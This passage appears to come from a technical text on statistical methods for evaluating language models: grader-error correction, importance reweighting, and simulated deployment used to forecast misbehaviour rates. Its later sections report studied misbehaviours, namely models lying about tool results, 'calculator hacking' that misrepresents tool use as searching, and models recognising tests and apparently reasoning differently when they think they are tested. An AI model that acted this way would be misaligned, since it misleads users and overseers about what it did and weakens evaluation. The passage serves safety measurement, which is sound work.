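An evaluator who wants only the distribution of accuracies doesn't need an estimate for each template. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, treat each template's accuracy $\theta$ as a draw from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If necessary, they mix up to four such curves. Given $\theta$, the number of correct answers $y$ out of $m$ is binomial. With one curve, averaging over $\theta$ gives

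$$\Pr(y \mid m) = \binom{m}{y}\frac{\mathrm{B}(\alpha + y,\ \beta + m - y)}{\mathrm{B}(\alpha, \beta)},$$

where $\mathrm{B}$ is the Beta function. They choose the parameters that make the observed counts most probable. Because the formula includes the noise from having few answers per template, the fit doesn't mistake that noise for differences between templates.

They compared this method with two versions of PromptEval on the same cells. The errors below are average gaps, in percentage points, between true and estimated quantiles on MMLU.

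| Observed cells per subject | PromptEval, no features | PromptEval with features | Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 8.53 | 5.90 | 3.68 |
| 600 | 5.31 | 2.99 | 2.42 |
| 1,500 | 3.11 | 1.05 | 1.49 |

The Beta mixture beat the version without features at every budget on all three benchmarks tested. The version with features beat the Beta mixture on MMLU at budgets of 900 cells or more, and on BIG-Bench Hard at every budget. The Beta mixture ignores differences in difficulty between questions and doesn't identify which templates perform badly.

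The same fit can predict repeated success. Suppose a developer wants to know how often an agent would complete a task 60 times out of 60, but can afford only five trials per task. Plugging in the observed rates goes badly wrong, because every task with five successes then counts as certain to succeed 60 times. With a single Beta curve, the chance of $k$ successes in a row, averaged over tasks, is

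$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^k] = \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{\alpha + i}{\alpha + \beta + i}.$$

Tironi and colleagues checked such predictions against 80 recorded trials per task. When predicting 60 successes in a row, the plug-in method was off by an average of 14 to 23 points in three collections of tasks, while the Beta mixture was off by 2 to 10 points. The Beta mixture did best on the collection with 3,600 tasks. On benchmarks with only 30 tasks, its 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide.

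The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the Beta curve. Five trials per task determine only the averages of $\theta, \theta^2, \dots, \theta^5$, however many tasks there are, and distributions with the same five averages can have different averages of $\theta^{60}$. A task with a 99% success rate passes all five trials 95% of the time but passes all 60 only 55% of the time. Once there are at least $k$ trials per task, a direct count is more accurate and doesn't need the curve.

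A fitted distribution can also serve as a prior for the success rate of a new program or prompt. In *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), ordinary programs tended to pass either all of a task's cases or none, while the success rates of prompts were spread out, with many prompts nearly correct. If half of all programs always work and half never do, one passed test is enough to show that a program always works. But if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a prompt that has passed five tests in a row still has only a 6/7 (86%) chance of passing the next.

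### Correcting predictions with a few labels

The methods so far depend on the model being roughly right. When the target is an average, the evaluator can use a predictor of any quality and still get an unbiased estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, adapted this idea from survey sampling. Suppose expert labels $Y$ are expensive and predictions $f$ are cheap, perhaps because a language model makes them. The evaluator averages the predictions over $N$ unlabelled prompts, then adds the mean prediction error on $n$ labelled ones:

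$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(Y_j - f(x_j)\right).$$

The expected value is $\mathbb{E}[f] + \mathbb{E}[Y] - \mathbb{E}[f] = \mathbb{E}[Y]$, whatever $f$ is. This requires both sets of prompts to come from the same distribution, and $f$ must not have been trained on the $n$ labels. As the two samples are independent, their variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y - f)}{n}.$$

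Suppose 40% of answers contain an invented citation, so that $\mathrm{Var}(Y) = 0.24$. The predictions have variance $\mathrm{Var}(f) = 0.16$ and leave a residual variance of 0.08, a third of the original. With 100,000 predictions and 300 labels, the variance of the estimate is $0.16/100{,}000 + 0.08/300 = 0.000268$, for a standard error of 1.6 points. An evaluator using only labels would need $0.24/0.000268$, or about 895, to reach the same standard error, which is about three times as many.

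Bad predictions can make the variance of the residuals larger than that of the labels. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiply $f$ by a weight $\lambda$ that they tune to the data and that drops towards zero if the predictions are useless. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$. With the best weight and plenty of unlabelled prompts, the variance is $(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predictions and labels. The share of labels saved is $\rho^2$, so saving two thirds of them requires a correlation of 0.82.

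Predictions of human preference can fall far short of that. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) had GPT-5.2 judge which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. GPT-5.2 matched the human choices 68% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.18. By the formula above, that would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 3%.

A predictor that uses only the prompt is also limited by the randomness in the model's answers. Even if it matched every prompt-level rate exactly, so that $f(x) = p(x)$, the residual variance would still be $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$. For the patchy model, which always fails on 1% of prompts, this variance is zero, and perfect predictions would replace nearly all labels. They would replace none for the even model, because it fails 1% of the time on every prompt and so has no variation between prompts to predict. In Miller's case, with rates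 spread evenly between 0 and 1, perfect predictions would reduce the number of labels needed by a third.

### How well success can be predicted

Real predictors are far from perfect. *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (2026) used linguistic features of prompts to predict performance in software requirements engineering. The best method, a random forest, explained about 40% of the variance on average. On one measure, syntactic relations alone explained nearly as much as all the features together.

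Asking a model to predict its own performance works less well for a whole task. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models given a description of a task were comparatively unreliable at rating their own skill on it. The probabilities they gave for individual cases were also poorly calibrated, but in many tasks the models were more accurate when those probabilities were more extreme, which helps in deciding when to ignore an answer. Performance also varied greatly between tasks built from the same dataset, so success on one task was weak evidence of success on another.

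People aren't reliably better at predicting how a model will perform. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites work by Nicholas Carlini in which human predictions of GPT-4's performance were barely better than chance.

### Right on average, wrong on each prompt

The correction in prediction-powered inference is a single number, so it can't fix errors that differ between prompts. Suppose the predictor assigns a 5% failure rate to every prompt, while the true rate is 0% for medical questions and 10% for legal questions. If the two fields are equally common, the mean error is zero, so the corrected average is right even though the prediction is wrong for every prompt.

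The problem is worse in regions without labels. If a field makes up one prompt in a thousand, a random sample of 300 labelled prompts has a 74% chance of missing it, which would leave no labels to check the predicted rate there.

To get a rate for each region, the evaluator has to make the correction inside each region. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, do this with a separate set of weights for each region, since a grader's scores may be informative about algebra and useless for geometry. Compared with labels alone, the variance falls by a factor of

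$$\frac{1}{1 - (1-\pi)R^2},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of the region's prompts that have labels and $R^2$ is the share of the label variance there that the cheap signals explain. With $\pi = 10\%$ and $R^2 = 2/3$, the factor is 2.5. This makes each label go further, but 50 regions with 300 labels each still take 15,000 labels. The method can borrow labels from neighbouring regions, for example from problems of similar difficulty, if accuracy changes gradually between them. That is the smoothness assumption again. Zhang and colleagues advise choosing a few regions of interest in advance instead of crossing every available category with every other.

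### Choosing which prompts to label

Labels are most useful where the predictor is likely to be wrong. An evaluator can label prompt $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$ and divide the prediction error by that probability whenever she does:

$$\Delta = f(x) + \frac{\xi}{\pi(x)}\left(Y - f(x)\right),$$

where $\xi$ is 1 if she labels the prompt and 0 if not. Since $\xi/\pi(x)$ averages 1, the mean of $\Delta$ over many prompts is an unbiased estimate of the average rate, provided every prompt has some chance of getting a label. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, show that the best $\pi(x)$ is proportional to the square root of the predictor's expected squared error at $x$, up to a threshold above which the evaluator labels everything.

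For example, suppose a cheap grader errs on 1% of easy prompts and 25% of hard ones, and 10% of prompts are hard. An evaluator who can label 10% of all prompts should label about 7% of the easy ones and 36% of the hard ones. The part of the variance that depends on labelling is then 42% lower than if the evaluator labelled 10% of each.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Estimating GPT-4's win rate with a typical error of 5 points took about 40% of the usual budget. The expensive rater in that test was itself a language model, and the cheap rater was a smaller model trained on its verdicts. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, choosing prompts by predicted error was hardly better than choosing them at random, because the predicted errors were all similar. Knowing the true errors would often have helped much more.

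Dividing by $\pi(x)$ is risky when the evaluator misjudges how difficult the prompts are. If she labels 1% of the prompts she thinks are easy, every error she finds there counts 100 times. In an evaluation of 1,000 prompts, one such error would move the estimate by 10 percentage points.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* that a small, fixed model can be used to choose which prompts to label for a larger one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted that method to longer generated answers in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, but it did no better than random sampling. They attributed this to the weights, because small and large models often differed on which questions were hard.

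Liu and colleagues instead have a small model answer each prompt ten times, then sort the prompts into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning. The evaluator labels a random sample from each group and weights the group averages by group size. The estimate is unbiased however the labels are divided among the groups, as long as each group gets at least one. Liu and colleagues give more labels to the groups whose answers differ more, but their formula keeps each group's labelling rate within 1.7 times that of any other. With 70 labels, this cut the squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling, and the average saving in labels was 23%.

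Results from earlier AI models can also help predict how a new model will behave on untested prompts. In 2025, Guanhua Zhang, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt questioned whether methods that use these results are worth using, because the methods rarely beat the plain average of a random sample when the new model was stronger than the earlier ones. *BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) found that several methods reliably beat that average.

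BayesAME groups questions that the same earlier models got right, and assumes that the new model will do similarly well on groups with similar records. It then picks the question expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the total score. It stops when the estimate has settled and its 95% interval is narrower than a limit the evaluator sets. But if many questions share the same record, which is common when there are few earlier models, BayesAME goes back to random selection. The new model may also perform differently on questions that were equally easy for all the earlier models. The estimate covers only the fixed benchmark, not the wider population of similar questions.

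### Graders that make mistakes

All of these methods assume the label $Y$ is correct. The label often comes from a language model, though, and can change with the wording of the grading instructions. Maia Polo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade the same four models using 100 differently worded instructions, and their ranking changed in 36% of cases.

Two numbers describe a yes-or-no grader. Its sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. If the true failure rate is $\mu$, the share of outputs it flags is

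$$r = q_1\mu + (1 - q_0)(1 - \mu).$$

Solving for $\mu$ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

$$\mu = \frac{r + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

The uncorrected rate can be wrong in either direction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This judge overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is above 75%, so the gap between a weak model and a strong one looks smaller than it is.

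The correction magnifies random errors because it divides by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$. This divisor is 0.6 for the judge in this example, and close to zero for a judge that is barely better than chance. The evaluator must also estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from outputs that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues calculate that if this judge accepts 30% of answers, the evaluator needs about 200 labelled examples to get an interval narrower than 10 percentage points, even with unlimited test prompts.

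A few classification mistakes on the labelled set can greatly change the corrected estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction on 65,704 pairs that GPT-5.4 had classified as similar or not similar. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 had correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If it had called 5% of a large set similar, the corrected figure would be 2.2%. With one more mistake on the 94 dissimilar pairs, the figure would be 0.9%, and with one fewer, 3.4%.

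Prediction-powered inference can also correct a grader, but under different assumptions. Suppose a grader has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and half the outputs in a labelled set are failures. The grader flags half of this set, so its mean error there is zero. On new outputs, of which 5% are failures, it flags 14%. Prediction-powered inference adds the mean error of zero, so its estimate stays at 14%. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives $(0.14 - 0.1)/0.8$, which is the correct 5%.

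But the formula works only because the grader's error rates stayed the same. They may change if the new outputs are harder to judge or come from a different model. Prediction-powered inference would not need to assume constant error rates, but it would need labels for a random sample of the new outputs.

When failures are rare, a grader's false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose one output in 10,000 is a real failure, and the grader catches every failure but also flags one acceptable output in 1,000. Among 10,000 outputs, it flags one real failure and about ten acceptable ones, so the measured failure rate is about eleven times the true rate.

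The formula would correct this if the evaluator knew the false-positive rate exactly. But to estimate the failure rate with a standard error half as large as the rate itself, she would have to label about 400,000 acceptable outputs just to measure the false-positive rate. If she ignored the grader and labelled random outputs by hand, she would need only 40,000.

Checking only the flagged outputs takes far less labelling. The grader can screen 40,000 outputs and flag about 44, and a person who reads those 44 will find the real failures among them, about four on average. This is the active approach with a labelling probability of 1 for flagged outputs and 0 for the rest, so the estimate is unbiased only if the grader misses no failures. If it misses half of them, about one in 20,000 unflagged outputs is a failure. Ruling out a rate that high would take 60,000 more labels with no failures, by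 the rule of three.

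## Whether the test prompts cover real use

Correcting a faulty grader does not change which prompts the evaluator tested. Suppose she sends a model 5,000 requests for references in medicine and history and finds no invented citations. By the rule of three, the model probably invents citations in fewer than 0.06% of such requests. But if a fifth of real requests concern an obscure field that she left out, the overall rate in real use could be anywhere from 0 to about 20%, and testing another million requests about medicine and history would not narrow that range.

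If nothing is known about the model, the average rates under two prompt distributions can differ by as much as the total variation distance between them, which is at least 0.2 in this example.

### Reweighting the test prompts

If the test includes every kind of prompt but in the wrong proportions, the evaluator can correct for it. Let $D(x)$ be the probability of prompt $x$ in real use and $Q(x)$ its probability in the test. The average rate in real use is

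$$\mu_D = \sum_x D(x)\,p(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[w(x)\,p(x)], \qquad w(x) = \frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

An evaluator can draw prompts from the test distribution $Q$, multiply each label by the weight $w(x)$, and take the mean. The weight is the prompt's probability in real use divided by its probability under $Q$. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The estimate is unbiased as long as every prompt that occurs in real use has some chance of being in the test.

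For example, suppose half the test prompts are medical and half are legal, while real use is 90% medical and 10% legal. Each medical prompt gets a weight of 1.8 and each legal prompt 0.2. If the model fails on 5% of medical prompts and 20% of legal ones, the plain test average is 12.5%, while the reweighted average is 6.5%, the failure rate in real use.

Reweighting increases the variance, because a few prompts with large weights can dominate the mean. Each label is at most 1, so

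$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_D) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[w^2]}{n} = \frac{1 + \chi^2(D \,\|\, Q)}{n}, \qquad \chi^2(D \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_Q\left[(w-1)^2\right].$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The effective sample size, $n/(1+\chi^2)$, is roughly the number of real prompts that would give the same precision. In the example, $1 + \chi^2$ is 1.64, so 1,000 test prompts give about the same precision as 610 real ones.

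In *Importance Sampling*, Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015) use $\mathbb{E}_Q[w^2]$ to bound the error for all bounded functions at once, and note that the bound is less useful for any one function. The loss of precision can be smaller for a particular behaviour. If the failures are mostly among prompts that the test oversamples, the reweighted estimate can even be more precise than one from the same number of real prompts.

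Evaluators often estimate the effective sample size from the weights in the sample, as $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. This estimate can be far too high. Suppose a field makes up 10% of real use but only one in 10,000 test prompts. Then $1 + \chi^2$ is about 101, and 1,000 test prompts have an effective size of about ten. But there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 comes from that field, in which case the sampled weights are all equal and the formula gives an effective size of 1,000.

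The evaluator also has to estimate the weights, because nobody knows the exact probability of a text in real use. One approach is to mix equal numbers of real and test prompts and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a prompt a probability $c(x)$ of being real, the weight is $c(x)/(1-c(x))$. When $c(x)$ is near 1, small errors change the weight a lot, since a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and 0.999 gives 999.

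High classifier accuracy is a sign that some prompts have extreme weights. In *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) study the same problem in medicine and social science, where researchers compare people who received a treatment with people who did not. They prove that if everyone's probability of treatment lies between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$, no classifier can tell the two groups apart with an accuracy above $1-\eta$. So if a classifier separates real prompts from test prompts with 99% accuracy, some prompts must have weights of at least 99 or at most 1/99.

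### How dimension enters

When prompts differ in several independent features, the weight of a prompt is the product of the weights for each feature, and the losses multiply:

$$1 + \chi^2(D \,\|\, Q) = \prod_{j=1}^{d} \left(1 + \chi_j^2\right).$$

A feature that is present in 50% of test prompts and 66% of real ones has a $\chi^2$ of about 0.1. On its own, it would shrink the evaluator's effective sample by 9%. Fifty such independent features would shrink it by a factor of $1.1^{50}$, or about 117, making 10,000 test prompts only as informative as 85 real ones.

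Suppose there are 50 independent features, each present in half the test prompts. To keep half of the sample, the evaluator would have to match real use to within about 6 percentage points on every feature. With 5,000 features, the margin would shrink to 0.6 points. D'Amour and colleagues prove more generally that if the weights stay within fixed limits, the average difference per feature must shrink towards zero as the number of features grows. The exception is when the features are so strongly correlated that most of their variation lies in a few directions.

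The number of features matters only because adding features tends to make the two distributions differ more. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) stresses that this doesn't always happen. Suppose real and test prompts differ only in their mix of topics, and prompts within a topic have the same distribution in both. Each prompt's weight then depends only on its topic, so the loss is the same for 20-token prompts as for 20,000-token prompts.

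The evaluator has to decide which features to adjust for. Adjusting only for topic keeps the weights moderate, but the estimate is wrong if real users also word their requests differently from the test prompts and the wording affects the system's behavior. Adjusting for everything she can measure makes her less likely to omit something important, but the effective sample size may fall to almost nothing. D'Amour and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in studies of treatments.

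### Many settings at once

A model may serve many groups of users, each with its own prompt distribution, which Wu and colleagues call an environment. The evaluator may want an accurate average for every group. As noted earlier, this can require on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$ prompts for $m$ unrelated environments. Estimating only the highest of the $m$ averages can take as many prompts, because any of them might be the highest.

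If the environments overlap, she can draw one sample from a shared distribution $Q$ and reweight it separately for each. Wu and colleagues measure how well the best shared distribution can do by

$$V = \min_Q \max_i \chi^2(D_i \,\|\, Q),$$

which they call the $\chi^2$-radius. It is the divergence for the environment that $Q$ covers worst, when $Q$ is chosen to make that divergence as small as possible. If all the environments are the same, $V = 0$. If no two have a prompt in common, the best choice is an even mixture, which gives $V = m - 1$.

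Suppose 100 companies use a model. For each company, 90% of prompts come from a shared pool, and 10% are of a kind that no other company sends. The best $Q$ takes 47% of its prompts from the shared pool and divides the rest evenly among the 100 special kinds, which gives $1 + V = 3.61$. By the variance bound, about 36,000 prompts are enough to keep every company's standard error at or below 1 percentage point. Testing each company separately could take 2,500 prompts per company, or 250,000 in total.

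Wu and colleagues prove that a sample of order

$$\frac{(1+V)\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough to bring all $m$ estimates within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. A plain reweighted mean would not give this guarantee, because one prompt with an enormous weight could ruin it. They therefore split the sample into blocks, compute the reweighted mean in each, and take the median of the block means. With about $8(1+V)/\varepsilon^2$ prompts per block, each block mean has at most a one-in-eight chance of being off by more than $\varepsilon$. The median is off only if at least half the blocks are, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the number of blocks. The logarithm in the formula is the number of blocks needed to cover all the environments. No method can avoid some such dependence on $m$, even when $V$ is at most 1.

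The approach also works for some infinite families of environments. For example, each prompt might be described by $k$ yes-or-no features, where each feature is present independently with probability $\theta$, and each environment has a different $\theta$. There are infinitely many values of $\theta$ and $2^k$ possible prompts, but Wu and colleagues show that about $\sqrt{k}\,\log(k/\varepsilon\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ prompts are enough for all the environments.

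The $\chi^2$-radius can make estimation look harder than it is. If a field makes up 0.1% of real use and one in a billion test prompts, it adds about 1,000 to $\chi^2$, although leaving it out would change the average rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Wu and colleagues therefore prove their matching lower bound only when no environment puts far more probability than $Q$ on very rare prompts. They also assume that the evaluator knows every environment exactly, but most evaluators have at best a sample of real prompts.

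### Replaying real conversations

A developer with records of real use can avoid weights by testing a new model on prompts that people sent to the previous one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI. They drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and deleted everything after each one. The candidate model wrote the next reply, and a language model graded it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the results of a tool. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour was the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model was released, they graded real conversations with it in the same way and compared the rates with the forecasts.

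The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It excluded business customers, API traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. The rates therefore apply only to the remaining traffic. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues changed their pipeline after the release but froze the new forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

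They compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. It covers nine kinds of disallowed content. Over three launches, the real rate for these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted seven (54%). The two methods differed in only five cases. Three of those concerned extremism, where the challenging prompts had produced no failures from any of the models and so gave no direction. Across all 27 changes, the simulation was right in 20 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

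Across 60 pairs of a category and a launch, the correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and real rates was 0.91. Some misbehaviours are hundreds of times as common as others, so a forecast can have a high correlation just by separating the common ones from the rare ones. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

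The formal comparison for GPT-5.4 gave a similar result. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that rates would not change, though it scored higher in 11 of 20 categories. It also scored higher in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but that comparison favours the simulation because it includes only categories where the no-change forecast is known to be wrong. A few of the forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies, show the range of results.

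| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) would have shown in advance that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, would nearly disappear, but the real rate was 21 times the forecast. The median error across all the launches was much smaller, a factor of 1.5.

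### Where the errors came from

A forecast for GPT-5.4 can fail because users sent it different prompts from those they sent GPT-5.2, or because the simulation ran the model under different conditions from the real service. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also running GPT-5.4 on its own real prompts. Write $r_{\text{old}}$ for the simulated rate on GPT-5.2's prompts, $r_{\text{new}}$ for the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's prompts, and $r$ for the real rate. Then

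$$\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r} = \frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{new}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r}.$$

The first factor on the right is the error from the change in prompts, and the second is the error from the simulated conditions. The two errors can partly cancel. In the worst forecasts, the simulated conditions were the main source of error. If the simulation had been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

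For this series of models, the previous model's prompts covered the next model's use fairly well. That may not hold when a product gains new tools or attracts new kinds of users. Prompts also change in the time between releases. The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during those periods. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations.

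They suspect that most of the error from simulated conditions came from using different software from the live service, which they have since fixed. Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because a reply may depend on files and websites that have changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, they had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. When that model had no extra information, a judge model asked to pick the real run chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable, when the second model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

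A constant error in the simulated conditions matters less when comparing two models, because it affects both simulations and largely cancels in the ratio. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) therefore compares simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. It predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, but 40% more sexual content. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own prompts, the median error was a factor of 1.2, but this excludes any error from a change in prompts. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the pipeline had changed too much. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

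### How rare a failure the simulation can find

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only a 10% chance of appearing in a million of them.

The lowest rate that an audit can detect is higher for new kinds of misbehaviour, because a language model has to find patterns that nobody has specified in advance. Williams and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.4 had introduced any new types, and assumed that their audit would catch every one that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 real conversations. A type with a rate of one in 35,000 would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Allowing for up to ten new types raises the chance of missing at least one to 5%. The audit found no new types, but one with a rate just below one in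 35,000 could still occur almost 30,000 times a day in a service that handles a billion messages daily.

The assumption about the audit has had little testing. Williams and colleagues knew of only one new misbehaviour in the period they studied, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Their audit would have found it before release, but it was fairly common, so this is weak evidence that the audit would find rarer misbehaviours.

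### Prompts that look like tests

Models can often detect tests, and may behave differently when they do. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and asked whether each was real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For each of six types of conventional evaluation, covering coding, mathematics and deceptive behaviour, it classified between 98.9% and 100% as tests. Many of these were recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

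These figures put a limit on what reweighting could achieve. About 94.6% of real conversations do not look like tests, but at most 1.1% of the conventional test conversations share that property. Sorting conversations into just two groups can only hide differences between distributions, so

$$1 + \chi^2 \ge \frac{0.946^2}{0.011} \approx 81.$$

If an evaluator reweighted 10,000 such test prompts to match real use, the effective sample size would be at most about 120. The evaluations that GPT-5.2 recognized every time may contain no prompts that could represent ordinary use.

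If a behaviour doesn't depend on whether a prompt looks like a test, the evaluator can leave that feature out of the weights and keep her sample. Leaving it out would be unsafe for some behaviours. In the evaluations of deceptive and similar behaviour, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Another model that read the reasoning also judged more often in the evaluations than in real conversations that thinking it was being tested had affected GPT-5.2's decisions.

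### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators cannot see OpenAI's records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The misbehavior rates predicted from these replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat of which of two models would misbehave more in a given category were correct 63.9% of the time.

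*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compares predicted and real rates of misaligned behaviour in five models. The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. When tested on the old conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at close to its real rate, although that behaviour did not exist when people wrote the prompts.

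Prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six misbehaviours most closely tied to agents and tools as for the rest. Two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Few involve the long tasks with tools in which these misbehaviours arise.

Very different sets of prompts can rank models in nearly the same order. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned reply. They compared the results with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. For the 11 models that appeared in both, the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary conversations provide information about high-stakes behaviour or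 because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults such as making things up. Agreement on the order doesn't show how often any of these models misbehaves.

### Topics, distances and lists of failures

"Coverage" can also refer to topics. An evaluator can sort a sample of real prompts into clusters by subject and report the share of real use that falls in clusters with at least, say, 30 test prompts. This would reveal a field missing from the test prompts if the clusters are fine enough to separate it from similar fields. But prompts on the same topic can behave differently, as Naser's requests for recent references and for seminal ones did. WildChat could match today's topics perfectly and still poorly predict how systems behave on long tasks with tools.

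With an embedding, the evaluator can instead measure the distance from each real prompt to the nearest test prompt. The average of these distances is the smallest Wasserstein distance from real use that she could reach by reweighting her test prompts. If the failure rate changes by at most $C$ per unit of distance, then predicting each real prompt's rate from its nearest test prompt gives an average error of at most $C$ times this average distance. With $C = 3.8$, the lower limit from the earlier example with Naser's data, the failure rates of two prompts 0.1 apart could differ by up to 38 percentage points. The distances also miss anything the embedding doesn't capture, such as text beyond the embedding model's length limit.

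Developers often organize tests by type of failure, writing some prompts for each type on a list. The list helps them remember known dangers, but it covers only failures that someone has thought of. No list would have included calculator hacking before GPT-5.1. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures will inevitably appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. Missing-mass estimates show how often a new type would appear, but only for prompts from the distribution that the evaluator sampled. Even when a type is on the list, the test prompts may bring out only its most obvious form.

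A large set of exam questions could cover every topic and every listed type of failure but still miss most real use, because few real prompts look like exam questions. Replaying real conversations would show how the model responds to the other prompts people send.

### Why difficult test sets are still useful

Deliberately difficult prompts produce far more failures per test than ordinary ones. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the Challenging Prompts for graphic violence, compared with 13.7 times per 100,000 replies in real use. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved the failure rate, a developer would need about 240 difficult prompts per model, or about 340,000 ordinary ones.

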